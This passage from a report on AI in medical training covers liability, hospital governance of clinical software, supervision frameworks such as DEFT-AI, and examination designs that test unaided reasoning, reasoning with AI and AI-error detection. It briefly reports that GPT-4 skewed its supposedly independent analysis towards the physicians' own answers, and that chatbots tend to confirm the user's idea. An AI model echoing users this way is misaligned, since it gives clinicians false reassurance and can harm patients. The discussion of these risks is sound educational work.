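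Professional responsibility is separate from legal liability. A partner article in the GP magazine Pulse warns that a doctor who bases a decision on inaccurate AI advice may be liable for any resulting claim. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that AI itself can't be liable in England and Wales because it has no legal personality. It is less clear how courts will divide liability between the doctor, hospital and developer.

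Doctors seem to accept their responsibility. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes a survey of nearly 1,000 UK doctors, 29% of whom had used AI in the previous year. Only 1% said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it, according to Pulse. That is reassuring about doctors who have formed their own opinion, but it is weak evidence about those who don't notice anything to disagree with, as in many of the experiments on wrong advice.

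### What hospitals can do

Even when clinicians are individually responsible, hospitals still have to manage their software. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published its recommendations in September, and the government has yet to respond. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants regulation to cover a product's whole life because AI products can change quickly and perform differently across settings. England's health safety investigator agrees in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that no single organisation can manage the risks alone.

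The Care Quality Commission says in *GP mythbuster 109* that general practices in England must use AI in a way that fits with good clinical governance. In a hospital, such governance would start with a named owner for each tool who has the power to switch it off. An owner who had to approve changes to drug codes might have prevented the failure of Boston's thyroid reminder. If the owner's name is on the screen, a trainee on a night shift also knows whom to tell about a fault.

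Local testing comes next, because the same threshold can perform very differently at two hospitals. A hospital can run the software silently first, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with what happened to patients. The number of septic patients needed to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points is roughly:

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

If 2.9% of visits involve sepsis, as at Mass General Brigham, the hospital needs about 3,200 visits. A small hospital might take months to collect them and would need far more to check particular groups of patients. Silent testing also doesn't show how staff respond to alerts, so the hospital still has to watch what trainees do once the alerts are visible.

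Incident reports can reveal faults that testing missed. The GMC requires doctors to report incidents in which software put someone at risk or could have done so. A trainee who spots and rejects a dangerous recommendation should therefore report it, even though the patient was not harmed. Otherwise the hospital may see only another override. Reports seldom reveal missing alerts, so the owner also needs to count alerts and test them on dummy patients.

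In a downtime drill, staff practise working without the software. They might lose the sepsis score and drug alerts for part of a simulated shift, go back to paper charts, and look up drug interactions themselves. The drill tests whether they know the backup procedure and, if the failure is unannounced, whether anyone notices that the score and alerts have stopped. Trainees should take part, because some will never have worked without these tools.

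Drills keep a service running, but they are too infrequent to maintain a skill. One session a year without software would add little to the 450 or so colonoscopies that a trainee may need to become competent. A trainee who did every tenth examination unaided would have done 45 by that point, enough to give some idea of their unaided performance. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. These safeguards are mostly untested, and reserving cases for unaided practice disadvantages those patients if the software would have helped them.

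### Is clinician vigilance a weak safeguard?

There are strong reasons not to rely on clinicians' vigilance to catch software errors. People become less watchful when software is usually right, the software often errs on cases they also find hard, and warnings have done little to help. Making clinicians responsible doesn't give them more time or knowledge, and it may reduce the pressure on a manufacturer or hospital to fix the cause of the errors.

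The protection that clinicians provide can be limited. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians stop 41% of the wrong ones, the share from the four conditions above. About 30 wrong recommendations would still reach patients. If the software made only 30 errors, no more than that would reach patients even if clinicians noticed none of them, and clinicians could stop some.

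But some errors are visible only to the person with the patient. A doctor who asks the breathless woman will learn that she buys ibuprofen at a supermarket, which no amount of software testing would reveal. Users also caught the mammogram recommendation for a two-month-old boy before the hospital's technical staff did. A trainee may be well placed to catch such errors, since doing so depends more on talking to the patient or recognising something absurd than on years of experience.

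Vigilance is useful, but a hospital shouldn't expect trainees to catch every kind of error. First-year doctors can reasonably be expected to check that the software has the right patient, drugs and history. They can't be expected to discover that it has gradually become less accurate, which only the hospital's monitoring could show. Recommendations that look plausible but are clinically wrong, such as treating a patient with a clot for heart failure, fall between these two. For those, trainees need a second opinion from someone who knows more and hasn't simply read the same screen.

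## How clinical supervisors handle trainees' use of AI

A supervisor is usually the person best placed to give a trainee a second opinion. Supervisors are senior clinicians who hear the trainee's account of a patient and approve or change the plan. They have always had to judge how much of that account reflects the trainee's own thinking, and AI makes this harder because a trainee can now present a well-organized list of diagnoses that a chatbot produced.

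### Reasoning first

In one approach, called reasoning first, the trainee examines the patient and commits to a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible causes) and a plan before looking at the AI's answer. A trainee who then changes their mind has to explain why. Writing the first answer down helps, because a trainee who has read the AI's list can easily believe they had already thought of everything on it.

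The practice can catch two kinds of error. If a trainee gives up a right answer, the supervisor can see both versions and ask what new fact about the patient justified the change. The AI's higher ranking of another diagnosis is not such a fact. The written list also shows gaps in the trainee's knowledge. If the first-year doctor's list for the breathless woman lacks pulmonary embolism and the AI's includes it, he and his supervisor both learn what he missed, which neither would know if he had opened the AI first.

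Having trainees reason through a case before they see the AI's output does little about errors that both make, such as those that arise because nobody asked the patient a relevant question.

### Experiments on who goes first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test with doctors. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them residents, worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the physician's and criticise both. The researchers randomised sessions of up to five people, so that physicians in some sessions could use the AI from the start, while those in others first answered with conventional resources such as UpToDate.

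| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Cases in which the AI's output included all three diagnoses a physician had listed unaided | 3% | 48% |

The 3-point difference in scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The 57-second difference in time could be too, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. For a trainee who consults AI about ten patients in a shift, committing first would therefore add roughly 10 to 15 minutes, not counting any discussion with a supervisor.

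The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's output. Afterwards, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. This supports showing advice early when the aim is the best immediate decision. But GPT-4 on its own scored nearly 90% on these cases, so physicians would tend to do better the more it influenced them. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, which would be a disadvantage with a less accurate system. They did not plant errors in the AI's advice or measure what the residents learned.

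In the last row of the table, physicians who went first had to paste their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, yet its output leaned heavily towards them. A trainee who wants an independent check should therefore write the first list somewhere else and give the chatbot only the findings.

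*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee schoolteachers rather than clinicians. Trainees who first wrote their own response to a classroom scenario were less swayed by misleading AI advice. The paper also warns that people may become attached to a first answer and resist good advice. Its proposed explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not measure them.

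Whether trainees work unaided before or after using decision support may matter less for their confidence in their own work. In *Can clinical decision support systems be an asset in medical education?*, students trusted their own diagnoses about equally in either order.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even trainees who commit to their own answer first. The student radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study answered before seeing each piece of AI advice, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Neither they nor Everett's physicians had to justify changing their answer to a supervisor. Explaining the change may be the most useful part of reasoning first, but it has the least evidence.

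### What trainees report and what teachers fear

Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 German general practice trainees between March and June 2026. Although none had received structured postgraduate training in AI, they typically described forming their own hypotheses first, then using an LLM to challenge or add to them. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Fourteen said the decision remained theirs.

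The same trainees were less confident on other questions. Seven saw a risk of accepting plausible answers uncritically, and three of them said this had happened to them or nearly had. Nine described a false sense of security. One pointed out that an LLM tends to confirm whatever idea the question suggests, much as GPT-4 did in Everett's experiment. Eleven worried about losing the ability to think critically or independently.

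Some teachers describe learners who turn to AI before reasoning through a case themselves. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen imagines a trainee who asks an AI for the most likely diagnoses from a confusing record before writing any assessment. Nguyen argues that such trainees become good at editing but get little practice at reasoning from scratch. In *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, Bedard says the technology helps her as a confident doctor, but she worries about its effect on her students and residents.

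These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Half of the German trainees were in at least the fourth of five years of specialty training, so they had illness scripts from which to form a hypothesis, whereas a student in a first clinical placement may have very few. The methods also introduce opposite biases. Of the 48 trainees Dreher's team contacted, 17 took part, and people talking to a researcher may describe their habits as more careful than they are. Teachers are likely to remember trainees who could not explain a diagnosis better than those who could.

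Neither source shows what trainees do when they are alone with a patient's record. A hospital could find out, at least for its own software, by comparing when a trainee first asked the AI a question with when the trainee first recorded a diagnosis.

### DEFT-AI on one case

In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025), Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin give supervisors a sequence called DEFT-AI for discussing AI with a trainee. The steps are diagnosis, discussion and discourse (D), evidence (E), feedback (F), teaching (T), and a recommendation about how the trainee should use AI from then on (AI). The first four steps come from an older teaching framework called DEFT.

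The sequence starts with an "AI interaction". *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the paper, describes this as a moment when software gives a judgement that the user can't fully retrace and must take partly on trust.

Suppose that at midnight a first-year doctor writes down heart failure and pneumonia as possible diagnoses for a breathless woman. He then types her age, swollen ankles, crackles, pulse and oxygen level into an LLM, which lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism third. He takes the first line as confirmation and reads no further, and in the morning she is no better.

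**Diagnosis, discussion and discourse.** The senior doctor asks the trainee to summarise the problem and say which diagnoses he had in mind before he opened the LLM. The doctor then asks what he typed, whether he tested the answer with a follow-up question, and whether it changed his thinking. His replies show that pulmonary embolism had not occurred to him, and that his prompt covered only the last two days.

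The senior doctor asks what evidence supports heart failure and what counts against it. The patient's ankles and crackles support it. She hasn't improved on the drug, but after one night that is only weak evidence against it. Asked the same about pulmonary embolism, the trainee realises he doesn't know whether she has had a recent operation, and he goes back to ask. The senior doctor also asks what the LLM based its ranking on. It used the findings the trainee had selected, so its agreement with him added little. They order the scan and leave the teaching for later.

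During feedback, the trainee speaks first, about what he missed in the case and in his use of the LLM. He might say that he should have asked about the past month, and that he treated the LLM's restatement of his own findings as a second opinion. The senior doctor then adds to this.

**Teaching.** The senior doctor teaches what the discussion showed the trainee did not know, in this case how pulmonary embolism presents in older people and how to write a better prompt. The trainee could have included the findings that did not fit and asked what missing information would most change the list.

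**AI recommendation.** For his next five breathless patients, the trainee will write his own list and ask about recent illness and surgery before he opens the LLM, then show the senior doctor both lists. Chang and Day (2025), in *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, suggest that supervisors decide at this stage whether the trainee should keep using AI for such cases and whether supervision should be direct or indirect. They also suggest that supervisors consider their own learning needs.

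In this sequence, the trainee reasons first with a supervisor present, although in this case the supervisor arrived after the decision. A trainee could also use parts of the sequence alone. UBC Faculty of Medicine's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* (2026) turns it into a self-check for medical students, who ask themselves what their differential diagnosis was before they used AI and whether they could defend it aloud to the clinician teaching them.

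### Centaurs and cyborgs

Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" gives the AI defined tasks and keeps the critical judgements, while a "cyborg" uses the AI at every step, repeatedly prompting and correcting it. For the breathless woman, a centaur would make the diagnosis and ask the LLM to list rarer causes for comparison, while a cyborg would build the whole assessment with the LLM.

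They advise the centaur mode for high-risk or uncertain tasks and the cyborg mode for well-defined, low-risk ones. UBC's guide gives drafting emails and study plans as examples of well-defined, low-risk tasks. Trainees should also be able to work without AI, and to switch between these three ways of working as the task changes.

This advice more clearly benefits the trainee's skills than the current patient. Everett's physicians exchanged assessments and criticisms with the AI on difficult diagnoses, and scored higher than they had with conventional resources. A senior doctor might reasonably work like a cyborg on a hard case if the AI is accurate. A trainee who does the same gets less practice at the reasoning they are there to learn. There is also a risk that nobody can later tell which ideas were the trainee's, which leaves a supervisor little to correct.

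### When the AI and the trainee disagree

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) argues that teachers have neglected open disagreement between trainees and decision support. If nobody discusses it, trainees may come to treat the software as the authority. The article proposes four stages: surface, explore, evaluate and decide. It uses an invented nursing case to show how they might work.

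A final-year nursing student is caring for a man two days after bowel surgery. He seems newly confused, and she counts 26 breaths a minute, which is fast. The ward's deterioration score rates him low risk and suggests routine observations in four hours. She thinks a doctor should see him now.

The supervising nurse asks the student what she thinks is happening and what worries her most before discussing the score, so that the disagreement comes out. If the nurse opened with "but the score is low", the student might well back down.

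They then discuss why the two judgements differ. The nurse asks which data the score used and when somebody entered them. The screen shows a breathing rate of 16, recorded four hours earlier, and the score does not account for confusion. The student's judgement is based on seeing the patient at 02:40, while the score is based on his figures from 22:40.

Next they evaluate the evidence. It would help to count the patient's breaths again over a full minute, check his oxygen level, pulse and blood pressure, and speak to someone who knows how he normally talks. Neither the student's confidence nor the agreement of a colleague who has only read the same score is evidence about the patient. If he is breathing 16 times a minute and was only drowsy, the software was right and the student has learned to repeat the count. If he is still at 26, they enter the new figures, and the score may rise and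 resolve the disagreement.

If it stays low, they still have to decide. Calling the doctor is worthwhile when

p × harm of a delay > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary visit

where p is the chance that the man is deteriorating. If a delay would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, they should call whenever p is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The student doesn't have to be probably right. She has to be right often enough, given what is at stake.

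The patient's record should show the next person on shift how the student and supervising nurse reached their decision. It might read: "Score low at 02:30, using observations from 22:40. At 02:45, breathing 26, newly confused. Student and supervising nurse judge him at high risk despite the score. Doctor called 02:50. Repeat observations in 15 minutes." If they had followed the score instead, a sentence explaining why would be just as useful.

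A separate teaching note could record the student's first judgement and the patient's outcome. The student may have gone home before anyone knows the outcome, and without it she can't learn whether her worry was justified.

### Supervisors who know less than their trainees

All of this assumes that the supervisor can lead the discussion. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a review of AI and physicians' skills, notes that teachers may not know the tools their learners use. Chang and Day describe a supervisor who sees a resident consulting a phone before presenting a patient and worries that the AI "knows" more than they do. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) accepts that many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers, and calls for the two to learn together.

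Shared learning should work well for the clinical half of DEFT-AI, since a supervisor needs no knowledge of LLMs to ask what evidence there is against heart failure. It is harder for the AI half, because someone who doesn't know that a chatbot's answer can be biased towards the user's own will be reassured by "the AI agreed with me". A supervisor and trainee could discover this bias together by entering an invented case in two new chats and including the trainee's diagnosis in only one. They would need to repeat this a few times, because Everett and colleagues found that the same case could produce different answers.

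Supervisors also have little time. Hill's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* presents DEFT-AI as a counterpart to the "one-minute preceptor", a method for brief teaching on ward rounds. Asking what the trainee thought before using AI might take a minute, but the full discussion of the breathless woman would take longer. At five minutes each, discussing 15 patients would add 75 minutes to the round. Supervisors will have to choose which cases to discuss fully, and the obvious choices are patients who are not improving and cases where the trainee's answer changed.

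### Use that nobody sees

Supervisors can only discuss AI use they know about. Much of the German trainees' use was on their own devices, and several turned to the LLM for reassurance a supervisor might have given. Dreher and colleagues worry that such easy support could compensate for gaps in supervision and so help them persist. Six trainees said they still took uncertain cases to colleagues or trainers.

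*Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes several levels of oversight. Supervisors would discuss AI output in ordinary teaching sessions and periodically read trainees' AI logs, and training programmes would audit use across whole cohorts. A set procedure would cover potentially harmful recommendations.

Logs of trainees' AI use would give supervisors a better record than memory, including the exact prompt. They are easiest to obtain from software that the hospital provides. On a private phone, a trainee who expects the log to count against them can use another app, and the log may contain patient details that should never have been entered.

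Supervisors may learn more about trainees' use of AI by asking openly. Hill warns that when teachers don't model their own use, residents use AI "badly — and privately". A senior doctor who says on the round, "I asked it about this drug, and here is what I checked," makes it easier for a trainee to admit to the same. UBC's rules forbid students to use AI to generate differential diagnoses independently, which might make some students less willing to admit doing so, since they would be admitting a breach.

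### Little evidence of results

Teachers have taken up DEFT-AI quickly. The US allergy specialists' academy (AAAAI, 2026) recommends it to those who train fellows, and *From authoring to editing* uses its three risks (deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling) to organise training in how to check AI-written notes. This adoption shows that teachers find the framework useful or at least appealing, but not that their trainees diagnose better, catch more wrong advice or perform better without AI.

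The same is true of the four stages for handling disagreement, which the article supports with illustrative scenarios. Both frameworks rest on sensible ideas, and asking trainees to reason aloud was good teaching before chatbots existed. But a hurried supervisor may ask the questions as a formality, and a trainee may learn to invent a "first list" after reading the AI's.

A fair trial would randomise whole teams, because trainees on one ward share supervisors and habits. Some teams would use DEFT-AI, and the others would spend the same time on ordinary case discussion. If the time differed, a benefit might come from the extra attention rather than the framework.

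### Guided use from the start, or delay

The argument for delaying trainees' use of AI is that they first need enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed erroneous LLM answers to clinical scenarios. Beginners would presumably miss more. Nguyen compares early reliance on AI to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

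UBC's guide largely follows this reasoning. Besides limiting the use of AI for differentials, it restricts AI to general study support and excludes real patient cases. Students may not independently use AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) in their first three years. In the fourth year, they need explicit approval and the patient's consent.

Supporters of early use reply that trainees already use these tools. The German trainees had taught themselves by trial and error. Eight asked for structured training, and six wanted teachers to show them examples of AI errors. A school that waits until the final year leaves students to form their habits alone. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* adds that AI can provide small lessons throughout the working day, as long as clinicians have to review each suggestion and later reflect on the outcome. *Augmenting apprenticeship*,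 on general practice training in Australia, argues that guided AI use particularly suits postgraduates, who direct more of their own learning than undergraduates.

The evidence for guided use is encouraging but limited. Medical students who used AI under supervision for a year reported better critical thinking, though they rated themselves. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*, a non-randomised trial, found that most of the weaker students scored higher on hybrid notes, which combined the scribe's work with their own. Some of that gain may have happened anyway, because low first scores tend to be followed by higher ones. Scores for the section on the patient's main complaint fell. Ten of the 47 students thought the scribe might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

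A fixed date may be the wrong way to decide when trainees start using AI, because a trainee can be ready to use it for one task and not for another. A second-year resident who reads chest X-rays well alone could start using a detector as a check, while still writing every differential for a breathless patient unaided. Supervisors could also introduce AI to beginners by working through its wrong answers with them in teaching sessions where no patient depends on the result. That would meet the German trainees' request while still letting trainees reason through a case before they see the software's answer.

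## How schools and training programmes test independent judgement

Supervisors see only some of a trainee's cases, so schools and training programmes also use examinations to decide who is competent. AI makes the results harder to interpret. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a US study in which eight nurses who had never done an ultrasound scan took a short course, then scanned the hearts of 240 patients while software told them how to move the probe. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. This could be very useful in a clinic without a sonographer, but it doesn't show how well the nurses could scan without the software.

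Testing students only without AI can also overestimate how well they would cope when it fails. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed far more errors when the alerts failed than when they had no decision support.

A test that students take unsupervised may measure very little of their own knowledge. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 80.6% on questions like those in radiology board examinations, but only 47.8% when it had to interpret an image. Newer models are stronger, so a student with a chatbot could probably pass many written tests at home without knowing much radiology.

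### Three separate tests

To find out whether a graduate can oversee AI, a school needs to test unaided reasoning, reasoning with AI, and the ability to detect AI errors, and report a separate score for each. If the scores were averaged, a student who scored 90% with AI and 40% alone would get 65%, which might be a comfortable pass.

El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that training should produce clinicians who can give good care both with and without AI. They want examiners to assess trainees' reasoning as well as their answers, although they acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling is limited. According to Sketchy (2026), a company that sells software for practising clinical reasoning, the *Nature Medicine* Perspective on never-skilling from Liu's team proposes requiring learners to catch, explain and correct errors planted in AI-generated reasoning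 before they work with the AI.

Examiners have to supervise all three tests to know whose work they are marking, but only the test of unaided reasoning excludes AI. Similarly, the "secure" assessments in the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education* are supervised in person but may allow students to use AI.

### A sepsis case with no alert

Many schools already use a suitable format, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). As *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* explains, candidates move through timed stations and perform a clinical task at each while an examiner watches, often with an actor playing the patient. The three stations below are invented, and a school would have to try them out before using the results to fail a student.

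In a ten-minute test, a ward nurse calls the candidate to see a 76-year-old man who had a prostate operation two days ago. He is newly confused and breathing 24 times a minute, and his blood pressure is 96/58, far below his usual 150/80. His temperature is normal. His pulse is also normal, but he takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart. The hospital's sepsis software has raised no alert.

In the software-off station, the examiner says that all decision support is down for maintenance, so the candidate can't infer anything about the patient from the lack of an alert. The candidate examines the patient, reads the paper charts, names the likely causes and tells the nurse what to do.

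The AI-available station uses a different patient, a woman with an infected bile duct and similar readings. The sepsis score is running and has all its data, but it is below the alert threshold. An LLM is open on the screen, and the candidate can use it or ignore it.

At the error-checking station, the candidate receives an AI summary about a man with an infected leg wound: "No sepsis alert. White cells normal. Confusion probably due to painkillers. Repeat observations in four hours." The laboratory page shows that today's blood sample clotted and the laboratory rejected it. The AI took the normal white cell count from a three-day-old sample, and the sepsis score had no current count.

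| Marks | Software off | AI available | Error checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finds the confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure | Gives the LLM the important findings, without the patient's name | Finds the outdated blood count |
| 3 | Suspects sepsis and explains why the temperature and pulse don't rule it out | Explains why a low score doesn't rule out sepsis | Explains why the missing count makes both the summary and the silent alert unreliable |
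| 3 | Asks for blood cultures, antibiotics and fluid without delay | Does the same, after checking the LLM's treatment advice against the hospital guideline | Sends a new sample and starts treatment without waiting for it |
| 1 | Calls a senior doctor | Tells the senior doctor what the AI contributed | Keeps the parts of the summary that are right |

A candidate fails any station in which their plan leaves the patient untreated until morning, whatever their total mark. Nursing students could take the same stations, with marks for repeating the observations and getting a doctor to the bedside quickly instead of for prescribing. Sonography students could check an automatic measurement whose markers are on the wrong part of the heart.

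### What a pass would mean

A pass in the software-off station would show that the candidate can recognise and start to treat this presentation of sepsis without help, but not that they would look as carefully on a ward where the software is running and has raised no alert. In the station, the examiner has told them that nothing else is monitoring the patient, which strongly prompts them to check for themselves.

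Passing the AI-available station would show that the candidate and the software together can manage the case. It would be weaker evidence of what the candidate contributed, because the LLM may have suggested sepsis as soon as it received the findings. Examiners could ask for a first answer before the candidate opens the LLM, but this would test a routine that the candidate may not follow at work. Recording the screen would interfere less with how the candidate usually works.

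The error-checking station would show that a candidate can find one kind of error in a document they know they have to check, but in practice clinicians often have no such prompt. Finding this error also takes careful reading more than medical knowledge, since anyone who opened the laboratory page could spot it. A school should also include errors that only a clinician would recognise, such as a summary with accurate data that dismisses the low blood pressure as normal for the patient's age.

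One error is also too few to measure how reliably a candidate finds errors. A candidate who catches half of all such errors has a 50% chance of passing a station with one error. A written paper could present ten short AI summaries, five of them wrong, and require candidates to catch at least four of the five errors. The first candidate would then pass about 19% of the time, while one who catches 90% of errors would pass about 92% of the time. The paper would also need to limit how many correct summaries a candidate may reject, because otherwise anyone could pass by rejecting everything.

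Candidates who met three septic patients in a row would soon guess the diagnosis. The school should therefore spread the stations over different examination days and mix in patients who have no alert because they don't have sepsis.

### Entrustment decisions that include AI

An entrustment decision is a judgement that a trainee may do a particular task with less supervision. The trainee might move from having a supervisor in the room to having one on call, and later to working alone. These decisions normally specify the task, such as assessing a deteriorating patient, and could also specify the software that the trainee will have.

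The ultrasound study shows why the task needs to be narrow. With guidance, the nurses got adequate images of the heart's main pumping chamber in nearly every patient, but adequate images of the vena cava, the large vein leading into the heart, in only 57.5%. A hospital could reasonably let guided nurses image the chamber and leave the vena cava to sonographers.

Results from the three tests could inform a decision about a resident who assesses patients for sepsis at night. The table gives some possibilities.

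| Unaided | With AI | Error detection | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Senior doctor on call, whether or not the software is running |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Senior doctor on call, and the resident discusses each case in which AI influenced the plan |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Senior doctor on call while the software is running, and present when it is down |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Senior doctor present in either case |

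The resident in the last row is the easiest to misjudge, because their everyday results may look fine as long as the software is right. The resident in the third row is probably rare, since someone who can't recognise sepsis alone will struggle to notice when an AI has missed it.

Such a decision should expire when the software changes substantially. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that an update can alter how a measurement tool performs, and a resident who knew the old version's weaknesses may not know the new one's.

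There is little published guidance on including AI in trainees' entrustment decisions. The reading list from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) includes a 2025 article by Gin and colleagues that applies entrustment to AI tools, which is a separate question from how far educators should trust a trainee who uses them.

### Detecting a decline

Repeated tests without AI could reveal whether trainees' unaided performance is falling. They work much better for a whole programme than for one person. Suppose a trainee who can solve 70% of cases alone takes a 20-case test every six months. The standard error of each score is:

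√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 14 points, so the trainee's score would have to fall by about 28 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the average of 100 trainees, a fall of about 3 points would be enough. A programme could therefore detect a modest decline across a year group long before a supervisor could be confident that any one trainee had declined.

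This calculation assumes that the tests are equally hard. Schools can check by repeating some cases from year to year, as long as candidates don't share them with later candidates. Trainees should also improve as they train, so a year group whose unaided scores stay flat may be as worrying as one whose scores fall. Neither result would prove that AI was the cause, because workload and teaching also change. Comparing trainees at hospitals that introduced the same software at different times would help.

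### What education bodies require and advise

Australia's Threshold Standards are a legal instrument that the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) uses to regulate universities, according to the Department of Education. Standard 1.4.4 requires students to demonstrate the learning outcomes of their course, so a university that can't tell whether a student or a chatbot did the work may be in breach.

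TEQSA commissioned guidance on how to comply from Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, and describes it as not prescriptive. Lodge and colleagues consider it all but impossible to detect AI use with certainty, so they suggest allowing AI within set limits, designing tasks in which using AI makes no difference, or supervising students directly. They add that allowing any AI use in an unsupervised task usually means allowing it for the whole task.

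A university can place its secure tasks at key points across the degree, put at least one in every subject, or combine the two. If every subject has a secure task, students must pass that task to pass the subject. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues think the degree-wide approach suits professional degrees well, and it may need fewer secure tasks. It also suits repeated testing, because staff collect evidence about the same student over several years. According to UNE's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA ‘Enacting Assessment Reform’*, the University of New England (UNE) planned to divide its tasks from 2026 into "assured" ones, where it controls identity and access to materials, and "learning" ones, where it accepts that it can't prohibit AI.

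In TEQSA's newer resource, *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future*, Lodge, de Barba and colleagues (2026) describe the skills students need when they work with AI, including evaluating its output and deciding when to rely on it or override it. They say students must build these skills on deep knowledge of their discipline, which is a reason to test that knowledge too. This resource is also advisory.

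In the UK, the GMC's *Engaging with assessments, policies, and procedures* tells medical students that assessment results must be "a valid and reliable measure of your ability". Students must submit their own written work and must not share examination content. These rules concern honesty, and a school could satisfy them whether or not it tests AI use separately. Pulse's *Medical schools told to teach future doctors how to use artificial intelligence* reports that the Medical Schools Council recommends that new doctors be able to describe the basic principles of AI, but a student could do that and still miss the outdated blood count.

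Regulators of other UK professions have mostly issued principles. The General Pharmaceutical Council, which accredits pharmacy degrees, set out its position in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in education and training* (2026). It has also joined five other regulators in a statement of principles for education providers to consider when designing courses. The signatories listed by the General Chiropractic Council include the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates many allied health professions, but not the GMC or the Nursing and Midwifery Council.

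The Council of Deans of Health's *New report* (2026) announces eight principles for generative AI in healthcare education, with human oversight as a central theme. The principles are advisory because the council represents university faculties of nursing, midwifery and the allied health professions but doesn't regulate them.

Examination boards are still working out their positions on AI. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), whose examination UK doctors take to become GPs, says a consensus is still emerging. People had asked it in particular whether trainees may use AI to write their learning logs. Supervisors use these logs to judge a trainee's progress, and they could learn little about the trainee's reasoning from a reflection written by a chatbot.

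The AAMC represents US medical schools but doesn't accredit them itself. It calls its seven principles "foundational guidance" in *Explore Critical Resources to Guide and Advance Your Use of AI*, and NEOMED's *Navigating the Future* (2025) describes them as flexible guidelines. A US school could therefore follow the principles without introducing any of the three tests.

A medical school may have a policy on AI in assessments but not know whether students receive guidance on using it during placements. In *FOI_26-036 Generative AI policies in Medicine programmes*, the University of East Anglia says that it gives medical students approved AI tools, doesn't use detection software, and has issued guidance to staff on AI in assessments. Asked whether students receive specific guidance on AI during clinical placements, it answers that this is "not known by the University".

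### What pilots have measured

Many pilot projects use AI to teach, and their results are only indirect evidence about independent judgement. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a randomised study of 12 radiology residents learning to grade breast ultrasound images. Residents who trained with detection software averaged 52 out of 100, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. Li's team conclude that such software can be nearly as effective as expert teaching, but a two-point difference between groups of about four residents can't establish that. The scores measure unaided skill only if the residents took the final test without the software.

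The evidence for courses about AI is weaker. After a three-day programme, radiology residents felt more confident in their knowledge of AI, and 75% said the content applied to their work. Li's team point out that most such courses report self-rated confidence or satisfaction, and few include an objective test. Confidence is a poor substitute for a test because wrong advice can also raise it.

A nursing programme in the United Arab Emirates has used AI in a practical examination. *Voices of Innovation* reports that students received a random psychiatric case and had five minutes to prepare. At one station they spoke with an AI-simulated patient, and at the next they answered an examiner's questions about the diagnosis, drugs and nursing care. The AI gave no advice, so the oral station comes close to testing unaided reasoning.

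In *Enhancing objective structured clinical examination performance through an artificial intelligence virtual patient*, Chan, Marjot and colleagues (2026) gave final-year students in Sydney a similar simulated patient to practise with. The 43 students in the main group volunteered and may have been keener than their classmates. Some US schools come closer to testing how students work with AI. *Smart questions, smart tech*, from UW School of Medicine and Public Health, reports that Johns Hopkins students work through AI-generated cases and then defend their decisions in a dialogue with the tool, but it gives no results.

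None of this shows that a student who passes an error-detection test will catch more errors on a ward. A school could test graduates a year later in simulated shifts, with several patients and one failed alert, and check whether their examination results predicted who noticed the failure. It could also give the examination stations to experienced doctors. If many of them failed, the stations would probably be measuring familiarity with the examination rather than competence.

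### Cost and fairness

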